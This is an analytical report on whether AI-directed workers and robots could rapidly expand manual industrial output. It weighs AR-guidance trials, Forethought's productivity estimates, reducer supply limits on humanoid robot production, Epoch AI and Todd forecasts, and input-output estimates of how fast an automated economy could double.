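| Gürerk and colleagues | 23, windshield repair | Smartphone | No gain at first, 13% less after four weeks | Better quality at first, then no difference |
| Bellos and colleagues | 12, cooking and applying a tourniquet | Paper | 29% more | 70% succeeded on the first try instead of 29% |
| Massa and colleagues | 14, aircraft wiring | Paper | 171% more | The same |

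The wrench accounts for much of the largest time saving. The system set it to the right force for each bolt and recorded the result, while people using the paper version had to enter the setting in a phone app and write down the result. Fau and colleagues also excluded data from times when the software crashed or the headset moved out of position, interruptions that would take up working time in a factory.

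The wiring result is the worst in the table, and wiring is one of the jobs a rapid build-up would need most. Massa and colleagues attribute the slow times partly to the headset's blurry video. They also cite much better figures from industry, such as a 33% cut in wiring time at Boeing. A better headset might explain much of the difference, but companies also have more reason to publicize successes than failures.

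Beginners tend to gain the most. The nurses' advantage disappeared once they had used an instrument set about four to six times. *New workers or new tasks* (2026) reports a larger experiment in which 34 professional naval maintenance workers completed 3,128 small tasks. They worked faster with AR guidance than with instructions on a desktop computer, mainly when they were inexperienced or were switching between types of task. This is encouraging for a mobilization, which brings in many newcomers and gives experienced workers unfamiliar products to make.

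It is less clear how much people learn while following the instructions. In the experiment by Bellos and colleagues, two-thirds of those who first used the AI assistant later succeeded without help, compared with half of those who started with paper instructions, but the groups were very small. The naval study recommends conventional training for people who will later have to work without the headset.

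Reviews of earlier research generally find that augmented reality (AR) reduces errors, but they disagree about speed. *Toward a Full-Stack Framework for Industrial Augmented Reality* (2026) concludes that AR reduces both time and errors in assembly and maintenance. *Design and Implementation of the Transparent, Interpretable, and Multimodal (TIM)* (2025) notes that several studies found longer times with AR, while others found shorter times.

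No published trial appears to have had AI direct electricians on a building site, winders in a transformer factory or machinists setting up machine tools. Nor does anyone seem to have run a test in which AI directed a whole factory for months. Earlier trials of generative AI seem to have mostly covered office work. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of randomized trials, mentions consultants, web developers and customer service agents. An early study cited in *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) found that AI made customer support workers 14% more productive on average and novices 34% more productive.

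The gains measured in short experiments may also be smaller in ordinary workplaces. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found that gains in programming were substantially larger in laboratory experiments than in more realistic settings. The same could happen with manual work, although better AI would tend to increase the gains.

### Forethought's tenfold estimate

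Forethought estimates that AI would make individual workers about twice as productive and organizations about three times as productive, and that people leaving desk jobs would roughly double the number of manual workers. Multiplying these gains gives a factor of 12, which Forethought rounds to about 10. It says it is uncertain about the size of all three gains.

Forethought bases its figure for individual workers on differences between people who do similar jobs. In one study of mostly manual work, one standard deviation, a common measure of spread, equaled about 20% of average output. A worker three standard deviations above average, roughly one in 740, would then produce 1.6 times as much as the average worker. Another study implies 1.9 times. Forethought rounds up to two because AI might help people do better than even the best workers today. The potential gain would be larger if a few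 people were many times better than everyone else, as suggested by a third study, which Forethought cites only in its estimate for robots. In that study, a worker one standard deviation above average was twice as productive as the median worker, measured in dollars, and a worker three standard deviations above was 25 times as productive. Forethought accepts that its factor of two could therefore be too low, but does not say whether the third study covered manual jobs.

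Instructions can close only part of this gap, because the best workers may also be stronger, more motivated or more practiced. Doubling a worker's speed means halving the time for each job, and most of the guidance experiments achieved much less. They also usually compared AR with written instructions, which experienced workers seldom need for familiar jobs. The industrial AR review puts the average benefit of AR training at about 0.6 standard deviations. If this carried over to work, output would rise by about 12%, based on the spread measured in the first study. A twofold gain is plausible for beginners on unfamiliar tasks but looks too high as an average.

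For organizations, Forethought relies on three papers about differences between firms. They imply that a firm two standard deviations above average (about one firm in 44) is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average firm. Forethought does not use three standard deviations here because AI cannot quickly improve everything that makes a firm productive, such as its equipment.

Some of that difference probably comes from better workers, an effect Forethought has already counted. If a leading firm produces three times as much as an average one with the same number of people, but its people are 1.5 times as capable, then organization accounts for a factor of only two, and the total falls from 12 to 8. Firms with better machines or higher prices can also look better organized than they are.

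Good management usually raises output more slowly than this. Most of the gain from the wartime Training Within Industry courses, for example, took years to appear. An AI manager could do far more than those ten-hour courses and could advise every firm at once. Still, a threefold gain would require firms to reorganize their work, and *From Automation to Augmentation* argues that the benefits depend heavily on how they do this.

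Forethought gives no detailed evidence that the manual workforce could double. Doubling it would be easier in a country where many office workers had lost their jobs. If 40% of workers already did manual work, two-thirds of the other workers would have to join them. Some would be unable or unwilling. The rest would need tools, protective equipment and somewhere to work.

The gains are smallest where machines are scarce. Suppose a machine shop runs one ten-hour shift, and each machine is idle for three of those hours because material arrives late. Each part takes 60 minutes. The machinist spends 20 minutes loading and setting up while the machine is stopped, and the machine then cuts for 40, so it makes seven parts a day.

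If AI guidance doubles the machinist's speed, loading and setup take 10 minutes instead of 20, and each part takes 50 minutes. If better planning also eliminates the idle time, the machine makes 12 parts a day. Adding a second shift of new workers brings the total to 24, or 3.4 times the original output. A shop that already ran day and night would gain only from the first two improvements, which would multiply its output by 1.7. If it also had no idle time to recover, its output would rise by 20%. AI might shorten the cutting as well, but raising output much further would take more machines.

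Many plants have room for another shift. American machine-tool plants did in early 1941, mainly because they lacked skilled workers. Inexperienced workers directed by AI could have helped there, but they would help less in a transformer factory whose drying ovens already run continuously.

Forethought makes a similar allowance in its separate estimate of how fast robots could multiply. The gains for workers and organizations together come to a factor of six, but Forethought assumes that AI would make robots multiply only two to four times faster, because new factories are hard to build quickly. Tenfold is therefore best read as an upper estimate for work limited only by a shortage of people. Where equipment is also scarce, the early gain is likely to be much smaller.

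### When AI speeds up part of a job

Suppose AI affects a share s of the time that a job takes and makes that part k times as fast. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, the unaffected part still takes 1 − s and the affected part now takes s/k. Therefore

speed-up of the whole job = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI makes half of a job ten times as fast, then s = 0.5 and k = 10, and the whole job runs 1/0.55, or about 1.8, times as fast. Even if that half took no time, the whole job would be only twice as fast.

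| Share of time affected | That part 2 times as fast | That part 10 times as fast | That part takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |

To make a whole job ten times as fast, AI would have to speed up every part of it tenfold or eliminate the parts that take up 90% of the time.

The following transformer order is hypothetical, but its total lead time is close to the American average in 2025. In this example, the stages follow one another, and AI makes design ten times as fast and manual work twice as fast. The last two columns differ in what limits the factory's output.

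| Stage | Without AI | With AI, ovens limit output | With AI, winders limit output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting behind other orders | 85 weeks | 85 weeks | 43 weeks |
| Design and approval | 8 weeks | 1 week | 1 week |
| Waiting for steel, wire and parts | 20 weeks | 20 weeks | 20 weeks |
| Winding and assembly | 8 weeks | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Drying, oil filling and testing | 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
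| Shipping | 5 weeks | 5 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Total | 130 weeks | 119 weeks | 77 weeks |

Design takes 6% of the original time, so making it ten times as fast speeds up the whole order by a factor of only 1.06 and saves about seven weeks. A faster winding crew saves another four weeks. If the ovens are already full, the customer gets the transformer 11 weeks earlier, but the factory makes no more transformers per year.

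The result is much better if the factory has ovens to spare and too few winders. Doubling the winders' speed then doubles deliveries, so the factory works through the earlier orders in half the time and the customer waits 77 weeks instead of 130. This assumes the factory can get twice as much electrical steel and copper each year. If it can't, the queue will shrink more slowly.

### Touch and practice

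A camera cannot show how tightly a winder is pulling a wire or whether a bolt is starting to strip its thread. Other sensors can supply some of this information, as the connected wrench did, and microphones can pick up a cutting tool that has begun to vibrate. Even with this information, a worker who knows exactly what to do may need weeks of practice to do it reliably.

A large trial of beginners in a biology laboratory shows the difference between advice and practical skill. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) followed 153 people for eight weeks. About half could use leading chatbots and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. About 5% of the chatbot group completed the main series of tasks, compared with 7% of the other group, a difference that could easily be chance, but the chatbot group tended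 to get further through the individual steps. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show how to do something.

This trial is a reason not to assume that expert advice quickly turns beginners into experts, though it does not rule out large gains from live guidance. The participants had to decide what to ask the chatbots, whereas an AI system with a camera could watch them and step in. The chatbots also made mistakes that newer models might avoid.

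An AI-directed newcomer would also need fixtures to hold a casting steady to within a few thousandths of an inch, as did the newcomers who did diluted work in the 1940s. Spoken instructions cannot replace these fixtures, and somebody would have to make them.

### Liability, licensing and consent

If a newcomer directed by AI connects a cable wrongly and starts a fire, it may be unclear who has to pay. The contractor, the AI company and the electrician who approved the work could blame one another. *From Seeing to Acting* argues that companies deploying smart glasses should be able to trace errors through the chain of responsibility. Until courts or lawmakers settle who is liable, insurers may refuse to cover such work or charge heavily for it.

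*AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (2026) warns that late or incorrect guidance can endanger workers, and argues that workers must be able to inspect and override that guidance. The ability to override protects an experienced electrician better than a beginner, who may not recognize a dangerous instruction. Noise adds to the risk. In the pump experiment, the system recognized 94% of spoken commands in fairly quiet conditions but only 68% at 80 to 90 decibels, about as loud as heavy machinery.

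Licensing and apprenticeship rules would also slow the use of newcomers, because a newcomer guided by an AI headset would not count as a qualified electrician. Workers might also object to a system that records every movement. It can help them avoid mistakes, but employers can also use the recordings to set a faster pace or decide whom to fire. Unions would probably demand limits, and some people would refuse the work. Forethought acknowledges that higher productivity could come with a loss of freedom.

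Emergency rules and high pay could remove many of these obstacles. A government could take over liability for approved projects, allow more learners per electrician and let qualified people inspect work remotely. Officials could make these changes within weeks if they considered the need urgent. Many people would accept constant recording for the kind of pay that data centers in Abilene reportedly offer.

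AI might also make relaxing some rules safer than it sounds, because it could check every connection where a human inspector checks only a sample. But it would have to catch the most damaging mistakes. If a badly wired cable destroys a large transformer, the site could wait more than two years for a replacement.

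## Robots as a replacement workforce

AI-directed labor still needs a person at every workbench. Robots that could do the work alone would avoid the shortage of people. They would also avoid the years of training, because engineers can copy a skill from one robot to every other robot of the same design. But the robots would have to be able to do the jobs that lack workers, and factories would have to build enough robots.

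### What robots can do

Most factory robots follow a fixed program. An arm on a car line may weld the same joint thousands of times and be unable to do anything else. *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI by Rivière and Denain (2026), covers robots that instead perceive their surroundings and decide how to act.

| Task | Rating in February 2026 | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | In commercial use | Over 99% reliable and close to human speed |
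| Sorting packages on a conveyor | Works in the laboratory | About 95% accurate, four times slower than a person |
| Inserting keys and other small objects | Serious limits in the laboratory | Usually three to five times slower than a person |
| Connecting cables inside a computer | Serious limits in the laboratory | Success only with ports that are easy to reach |
| Assembling flat-pack furniture | Early research | A robot positioned planks while a person drove the screws |

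Robots have done best where a company could design the workplace around them, and worst where the objects and surroundings kept changing, as on a building site. Construction robots mostly handle single steps, such as demolition, bricklaying or surveying, while thousands of driverless trucks already work in remote mines with little supervision.

In the review, the task closest to an electrician's work is at CATL, a Chinese battery maker, where humanoid robots plug connectors into battery packs. The company claims 99% reliability at human speed. This is impressive because the attached cables twist and sag. But an electrician also has to bend conduit, pull cables through it and find faults, in a building that changes every week.

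*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Carolina Parada, 2026) introduced a newer Google DeepMind model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. In a trial with Mercedes-Benz, the model controlled Apollo 2 humanoids on working car production lines in Hungary and Germany. According to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026), the robots picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them in the matching containers, while a second model tracked the job's progress. The robots succeeded 96% of the time, but Google DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts they made or how fast the line ran.

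If the 96% applies to each bracket, a robot that handles 500 brackets in a shift makes 20 mistakes that someone has to fix. A car plant can tolerate that if people are nearby. But in a 30-step job where any mistake spoils the result, a 96% success rate at each step gives a good result only 29% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the job succeeds 97% of the time.

The February review predates the fall of 2026, when general-purpose language models became much better at controlling robots by writing code. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), leading models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, a head camera and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts, from which it could keep only its own notes and code. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

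The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, and the runner-up, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, in 43. GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeded at fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. But in 90 attempts, the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack and no laundry in the washing machine. Robots trained for a particular job can do better. Rivière and Denain describe one, made by the company Figure, that loads a dishwasher about 40% more slowly than a person.

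Results on real robots are also improving quickly. The robotics company XDOF tests AI models on two-armed robots, which attempt 16 tasks 30 times each. The success rate of OpenAI's best model rose from 19.6% to 41.2% in two months, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from the robot-evaluation firm Playground, combines results from many tests. It found no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026, then rapid progress in the next three months. Still, on one leading set of real-robot tests, the best language model finished one in ten of the hardest tasks. Counting failed attempts, each success took about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. If the pace since September held for another year, the best model would finish nine in ten,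 at about three minutes and $12 each. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would finish about a quarter.

Even $12 for three minutes is $240 an hour, about eight times what the median American electrician earns. Computing costs would also have to fall before language models could take over much ordinary manual work.

Robots may need less sense of touch than engineers had assumed. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the creator of a set of robot challenges says he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. The company Physical Intelligence used human demonstrations to train a robot to turn a key in a lock without a force sensor. But the robot's success rate across the challenges averaged about 52%, and the company did not show it opening an unfamiliar lock.

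Rivière and Denain found that robots typically work three to ten times more slowly than people, though long hours can make up for much of the difference. A robot that works at a quarter of human speed for 20 hours every day does 35 hours of human work a week, nearly a full-time job.

A robot's slowness matters more when it ties up a scarce machine. In the machine shop described earlier, a machinist spends 20 minutes loading and setting up each part, and the machine then cuts for 40. A robot four times slower would take 80 minutes to load and set up each part, so the machine would make 10 parts in 20 hours, compared with 20 if human crews ran it.

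No robot in these tests wired a building, wound a transformer or set up a machine tool. Robots might learn such jobs within a few years at the current rate of progress, but nobody has yet shown one doing them reliably.

### Current output and past surges

In its April 2026 report on robot production, Epoch AI considers what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. Demand for them would be almost unlimited, but manufacturers would start from very different levels of output.

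| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuums | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Epoch AI warns against projecting the growth in humanoid robot output far into the future. Output started from almost nothing, and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. The trend for four-legged robots is more reliable because companies already use them for inspection and security. Chinese makers have also cut the price of four-legged robots to as little as $1,600.

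Epoch AI looked at six historical cases to estimate how much a surge in demand would speed up growth in output. In the table, a growth factor of 2 means output doubled each year. The last column shows the growth factor after the surge began divided by the factor before it.

| Product | Yearly growth factor before | Yearly growth factor after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
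| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| First-person-view drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Epoch AI treats an acceleration factor of 1.4 to 2.2 as the most relevant range. Output of four-legged robots now grows by a factor of about 2.3 a year. Multiplying the two gives annual growth by a factor of 3.2 to 5, so output would double about every five to seven months.

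The table's figure of 32% annual growth for drones flown through a camera feed looks too low. Epoch AI also says that production of these drones grew from small workshops to more than 2 million a year during the war, which would have taken much longer at 32% a year. The figure probably covers a wider class of drones. Synthetic rubber grew fastest, but it started from almost nothing, and the industry took four years to build even with huge government funding.

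Today's military expansions are slower than the wartime ones. The planned increase in Patriot interceptor output, for example, requires a growth factor of only about 1.3.

Epoch AI assumes that output of humanoid robots reaches 200,000 a year by the end of 2027 and is then doubling every nine months, or growing 2.5-fold a year. A surge in demand at that point would raise annual growth to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold. Three years later, manufacturers would be making roughly 10 to 30 million humanoids a year, if they had enough factories and parts.

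### Robot factories

Tesla's car plant in Shanghai took eight months from groundbreaking to trial production. Epoch AI thinks a robot factory in China could open in six to nine months if cost were not a constraint, though ten to twelve months is more usual. In most Western countries, a new factory takes two years or more.

Converting an American car plant is much quicker. Ford switched its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, from gasoline to electric vehicles in eight to ten months, and Epoch AI gives a general range of six to ten months. This supports the plan in *AI 2027* to start with existing car factories, at least for the final assembly of robots.

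The factory space needed is less certain. Epoch AI bases its estimate on RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot humanoid factory belonging to the American company Agility. If RoboFab reaches 60% of its target of 10,000 robots a year, it will make about 0.09 humanoids per square foot a year, similar to the density of car production. At that rate, making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas.

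But RoboFab currently makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, at most a twelfth of what the estimate assumes. The number of workers is also uncertain. Based on battery and car plants, Epoch AI expects the 20 factories to need 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. RoboFab plans to have a staff of 500, and at the same ratio of staff to floor space, the 20 factories would need nearly 800,000 people. Larger factories should need fewer workers per robot, but a manufacturer would have to achieve this before robots could take over the assembly work.

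### How reducers limit output

Electric motors turn fast but with little force, while a robot's knee has to turn slowly and lift a heavy load. A reducer, the precision gearbox between the motor and the joint, trades speed for turning force. Humanoid robots typically contain 20 to 40 reducers, which come in three main types.

In a planetary reducer, the motor turns a small central gear. Several planet gears roll around it inside a fixed, toothed ring, and the frame that holds them drives the joint. With 20 teeth on the central gear and 60 on the ring, the frame turns once for every four turns of the motor, which multiplies the turning force by four, minus losses to friction. Designers often use planetary reducers in a robot's thighs, which carry heavy loads.

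A cycloidal reducer, common in robot elbows, has an off-center shaft that rolls a lobed disc around a circle of pins. With 40 pins and 39 lobes, each turn of the shaft moves the disc by one lobe, so the joint turns at 1/39 of the motor's speed.

Strain wave gears fit into tight spaces such as a robot's wrists. An oval plug turns inside a thin steel cup and presses the cup's teeth against a rigid ring. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring has 202, the cup moves back two teeth with each turn of the plug, so the joint turns 100 times more slowly than the plug.

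To make a steel gear, a machinist turns a blank on a lathe, and a gear-cutting machine forms the teeth. A furnace treatment then hardens the gear, but the heat distorts the metal slightly, so a precision grinder usually has to bring the teeth to their final shape. Workers then fit the gears and bearings together and measure how much slack remains. If a robot's shoulder has a tenth of a degree of slack, its hand, 60 centimeters away, can move by a millimeter, which is enough to miss a small hole.

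Epoch AI estimates that the world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, 2 million cycloidal ones and 12 million strain wave gears. Its typical humanoid needs six planetary and four cycloidal reducers, and its figures imply about 12 strain wave gears. Therefore

humanoids per year = min(3 million/6, 2 million/4, 12 million/12) = 500,000

This is about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025. Doubling the output of planetary reducers alone would not raise production, because cycloidal reducers would still limit it to 500,000. The real limit is lower, since the calculation assumes that every reducer in the world goes into humanoids, leaving none for robotic arms or machine tools.

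Other parts become scarce later. Existing output of torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, which measure the position of a joint, would be enough for 1.25 million humanoids a year. Output of planetary roller screws, which turn rotation into straight movement, would be enough for 1.5 million, and output of servo motors for about 4.5 million. Factories already make enough cameras, bearings, batteries and wiring for the first few million robots.

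Half a million humanoids a year would be a small addition to a whole economy's workforce, but it could greatly enlarge a single trade. Expanding the American electrician workforce by a quarter would require about 175,000 more people, and adding them would take 14 years with twice as many apprentices. If a humanoid could do an electrician's job, the world's existing reducer factories could make enough reducers for that many robots in about four months, so the main limit in a scarce trade is what robots can do.

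Reducer makers can expand more easily than the foundries that cast turbine blades. They work to tolerances of micrometers but don't need clean rooms, and Chinese manufacturers are investing heavily and accepting low profits. Epoch AI expects output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. If demand surged, output could rise by a factor of 10 to 30, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. A tenfold rise in three years would be faster than the growth in American machine tool sales between 1939 and 1942, which was less than eightfold.

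Dexterous hands could make the shortage worse. Tesla's current Optimus design has about 50 actuators (motorized joints) in each hand, which could triple the number of reducers per robot. If all the extra reducers were strain wave gears, each humanoid would need about 56 strain wave gears, and world supply would be enough for only 214,000 robots. Finger reducers are also much smaller than other kinds, so existing factories may not be able to make them.

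A designer can instead give the robot simple grippers, or put two arms on a wheeled base, which needs no hip, knee or ankle joints. Legs add little to a robot that loads machines or moves parts across a flat factory floor.

### Epoch's forecast and *AI 2027*

Epoch AI combines these limits in a forecast that assumes demand surges at the end of 2027. Manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building capacity, leaving about two years of rapid growth in humanoid production. The table shows annual production rates at the end of 2030.

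| Type of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible or ambitious | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5 to 3 million | 5 to 10 million | Over 15 million, if things go unusually well |
| Quadrupeds | 2 to 5 million | 8 to 15 million | 20 million, plausible but near the limit set by reducers |
| Drones | 100 to 200 million | 300 to 500 million | 1 billion, hard to reach |

The zones in *AI 2027* make a million robots a month by the end of 2028, or 12 million a year. If most of these are humanoids, output exceeds the plausible range two years before the date that range applies to. Output would have to rise 60-fold in 2028 from the 200,000 a year projected for the end of 2027, doubling about every two months.

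The world passed a million robots a month some time ago if every kind counts. It made an average of 2.75 million wheeled robots a month in 2025, but wheeled robots such as vacuum cleaners cannot build factories. Humanoids, four-legged robots and arms are closer to what the scenario needs, and their combined output was about 56,000 a month. Reaching a million would take an 18-fold increase, which is still very fast growth, although a fixed arm is much easier to make than a humanoid.

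The forecast also assumes that human engineers and managers run the expansion, and it leaves out the contribution of robots that help build more robots. Epoch AI expects that contribution to speed up production after the first few waves, once companies have put many capable robots to work. The forecast therefore covers what people could do with much better robots, and superintelligent managers might expand production faster.

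### The case for much faster growth

Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, argues that converted car factories could perhaps make a billion robots a year in under five years. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms of cars. A humanoid weighs about 80 kilograms. If the converted factories produced half that total weight in robots, they could make about 840 million humanoids a year, which Todd rounds to a billion.

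Todd expects strong demand because prices should fall. If each doubling of output cuts costs by 20%, as it did for solar power, a thousandfold increase would lower the price of a humanoid from $100,000 to about $10,000. Spread over three years of continuous work, that is 40 cents an hour. He also expects the cost of running the AI to fall threefold each year. At that rate, the $240 an hour implied by Playground would drop to an electrician's wage in about two years.

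The estimate by weight is weaker, because a car plant cannot readily make gearboxes for robots. A billion humanoids a year would need 6 billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times current output. In the LessWrong forum discussion *how quickly could robots scale up*, one commenter pointed out that humanoids have many more complex parts per kilogram than cars, so they need more machine time. Todd accepted that he should have halved his estimate for this reason, but considered the change small for a calculation meant to be right only within a factor of ten.

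Todd also repeated a suggestion that the batteries would need ten times the world's current lithium production, which seems too high. A billion robots with 2-kilowatt-hour batteries would need 2 billion kilowatt-hours of capacity, about what battery factories already make each year. Those factories would have to double their output to supply both the robots and their other customers, which is a large expansion but much smaller than the one needed for reducers.

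Maintenance could bring back the shortage of skilled workers. Another commenter pointed out that technicians often have to fly in to service factory robots. Todd replied that after a large expansion, robot repair shops would be as common as garages, and guessed that maintenance would cost little compared with the robot. Someone calculated that a car driven 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years, 22 times as far as a typical American drives, and would need far more maintenance. If one technician could maintain 50 robots, 10 million robots would need 200,000 technicians, until robots could repair one another.

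Todd acknowledges that growth could be much slower. If car factories proved unsuitable and output only doubled each year, going from 10,000 robots to a billion would take 17 years. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* similarly expects 10 to 20 years between the first fully capable humanoid and 100 million or a billion affordable ones. Todd guesses that superintelligence could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than historical precedents.

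The boldest forecast in the LessWrong discussion is that the world would be making a billion humanoid robots a year within about a year of superintelligence. The commenter, who calls this a wild guess, starts with a world without superintelligence that treats humanoids as the key to winning a war. In that world, annual output would grow tenfold each year and reach a billion in five years. A superintelligence would reach the same output in about one year. It would first take a week to draw up a plan for refitting factories within six months to make a million humanoids a year.

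Even the first part of this is faster than the wartime record. Todd replied that no country kept up tenfold growth for five years during the Second World War. At the growth rates Epoch AI found for fighter planes and synthetic rubber, going from 10,000 to a billion robots would take between seven and a half and eleven years. A fivefold speed-up, which Todd finds plausible, would cut that to between one and a half and a little over two years.

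The commenter responds to worries about bottlenecks mainly by comparing two rocket companies. Elon Musk's SpaceX seems to move about five times as fast as Blue Origin, so bottlenecks evidently do not stop a well-run company from far outpacing its rivals. A superintelligence should surpass Musk by at least as much as Musk surpasses a typical competitor. It could also run many copies of itself, while Musk is one person with a limited staff.

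The comparison is a good reason not to treat ordinary firms' lead times as fixed. But it covers only two companies, and the gap between them is unusually large. A single company can also get ahead by hiring the best machinists and paying suppliers to serve it first, which a whole economy expanding at once cannot do.

SpaceX also makes many of its own parts, which adds capacity, but it has spent more than two decades building up its workshops. Musk's companies still run into bottlenecks, as shown by his suggestion that they may have to make their own turbine blades. Tesla's growth is a closer comparison for mass production, and Todd notes that in many years it more than doubled its car output. Even at five times that speed, reaching a billion robots would take more than three years.

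The commenter's plan first calls for making humanoids at a rate of a million a year within six months. Ford's plant conversion suggests that this timeline is feasible if a superintelligence managed the work slightly better than Ford did. That rate would also require twice as many planetary and cycloidal reducers as the world now makes, which reducer makers might manage with extra shifts and some borrowed grinders. The plan then calls for a thousandfold increase in the following six months, which would require the superintelligence to equip thousands of new gear factories or design a robot that needs no precision reducers.

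## How build times change the growth of an automated industry

A new gear factory needs grinders, steel and electricity, and the makers of all three need gears and machines. If robots could do every job in this network, its growth would depend on how quickly the whole network could build a copy of itself. Forethought uses the term "industrial explosion" for the accelerating growth that might follow. Several estimates suggest that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. But that pace applies to an economy that has already reorganized around making machines, and a mobilization happens before then.

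### Three estimates near one year

The simplest estimate comes from the car-factory argument in *AI 2027*. If a car factory can make its own weight in cars within a year, an automated factory that made factory equipment instead might reproduce itself in about the same time. *AI 2027* adds that this could greatly understate the eventual speed, because plants and insects often double in weeks.

The comparison leaves out the car factory's suppliers. Suppose a plant weighs 300,000 tons and makes 200,000 cars a year at 1.5 tons each, so it produces its own weight in cars in one year. If the steelworks, parts factories and power stations that serve it weigh another 600,000 tons, the whole chain takes three years to produce its own weight. Precision grinders are also harder to make, ton for ton, than cars.

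Forethought measures capital and output in dollars instead of weight. In 2022 American manufacturers had $5.4 trillion of physical capital and produced $2.6 trillion of value added, which is sales minus purchased materials and services. (The note gives these figures in billions, but they only make sense in trillions.) At that rate, manufacturers would need about two years to produce as much capital as they already had. If every new machine immediately helped to make more machines, doubling their capital would take only 1.4 years.

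Forethought then adjusts its two-year estimate of the doubling time. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, but Forethought considers this a small correction. The estimate also leaves out labor, which is roughly half of the cost. But robots should be cheaper than people, and Forethought expects the gain from running factories day and night to outweigh the cost of the robots. Finally, AI management might make doubling two to four times faster, which brings the estimate to a year or less.

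A second calculation estimates how long a robot would take to pay for itself. A humanoid that worked around the clock at twice the average worker's productivity would do about $240,000 worth of work a year, so if it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price assumes that manufacturers can spread the cost of a factory over many years. If they normally spread it over ten and now have to recover it in one, the factory's share of each robot's cost rises tenfold. Forethought therefore lengthens the estimate to between one and two years, then cuts it to about a year or less because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of the price.

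Forethought's main text gives an initial doubling time of about a year, but its appendix ends with "on the order of a few years". The longer figure fits Forethought's historical examples better. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars doubled about every two years when demand was high, and the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

The most detailed estimate comes from Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he used government data on 402 American industries and also estimated a doubling time of roughly a year.

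The three estimates are less independent than they look. Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting the comparison of capital and value added, and *AI 2027* basically agrees with Forethought's analysis and refers readers to it.

### Input-output tables and the fastest possible growth

An input-output table lists what every industry buys from every other. The entries for aluminum smelting include the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminum. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and American military planners later used it to study how fast industry could remobilize for a war with the Soviet Union.

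The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. A simple example is an economy with two industries, both run by robots. Each machine in a machine shop uses two tons of steel a year to make one new machine. Each machine in a steelworks makes four tons of steel a year. If there are 300 machines, the economy grows fastest with 200 in machine shops and 100 in steelworks. The steelworks then make 400 tons, exactly what the shops need for 200 new machines. With any other division, some shops run out of steel or some steel goes unused.

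A new machine therefore takes one machine-year of work in the shop and half a machine-year in the steelworks, so

growth rate = 1 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67 a year

Because new machines also make machines, the stock doubles in just over a year. If a tenth of the machines wear out each year, the growth rate falls to 0.57 per year and doubling takes 1.2 years. Speeding up the machine shops alone has a limited effect, because even if they worked infinitely fast, each new machine would still take half a machine-year in the steelworks.

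In his technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder solves the same problem for hundreds of industries at once and adds the robots and computers that would replace their workers. He finds the following doubling times. The central estimate assumes that a robot body costs $30,000.

| How long plants run | Central cost of robots and computing | Ten times the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Current hours | 1.2 years | 2.1 years |
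| Around the clock, with stops for maintenance | 0.9 years | 1.5 years |
| Every hour of the week | 0.55 years | 1.0 year |

In Binder's tables, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips makes doubling take almost twice as long, though he writes that it would not affect growth significantly. The estimate varies less across countries. Assuming free labor and using less detailed data, the doubling time is 1.3 years for the United States, 1.8 for Germany and 1.0 for France.

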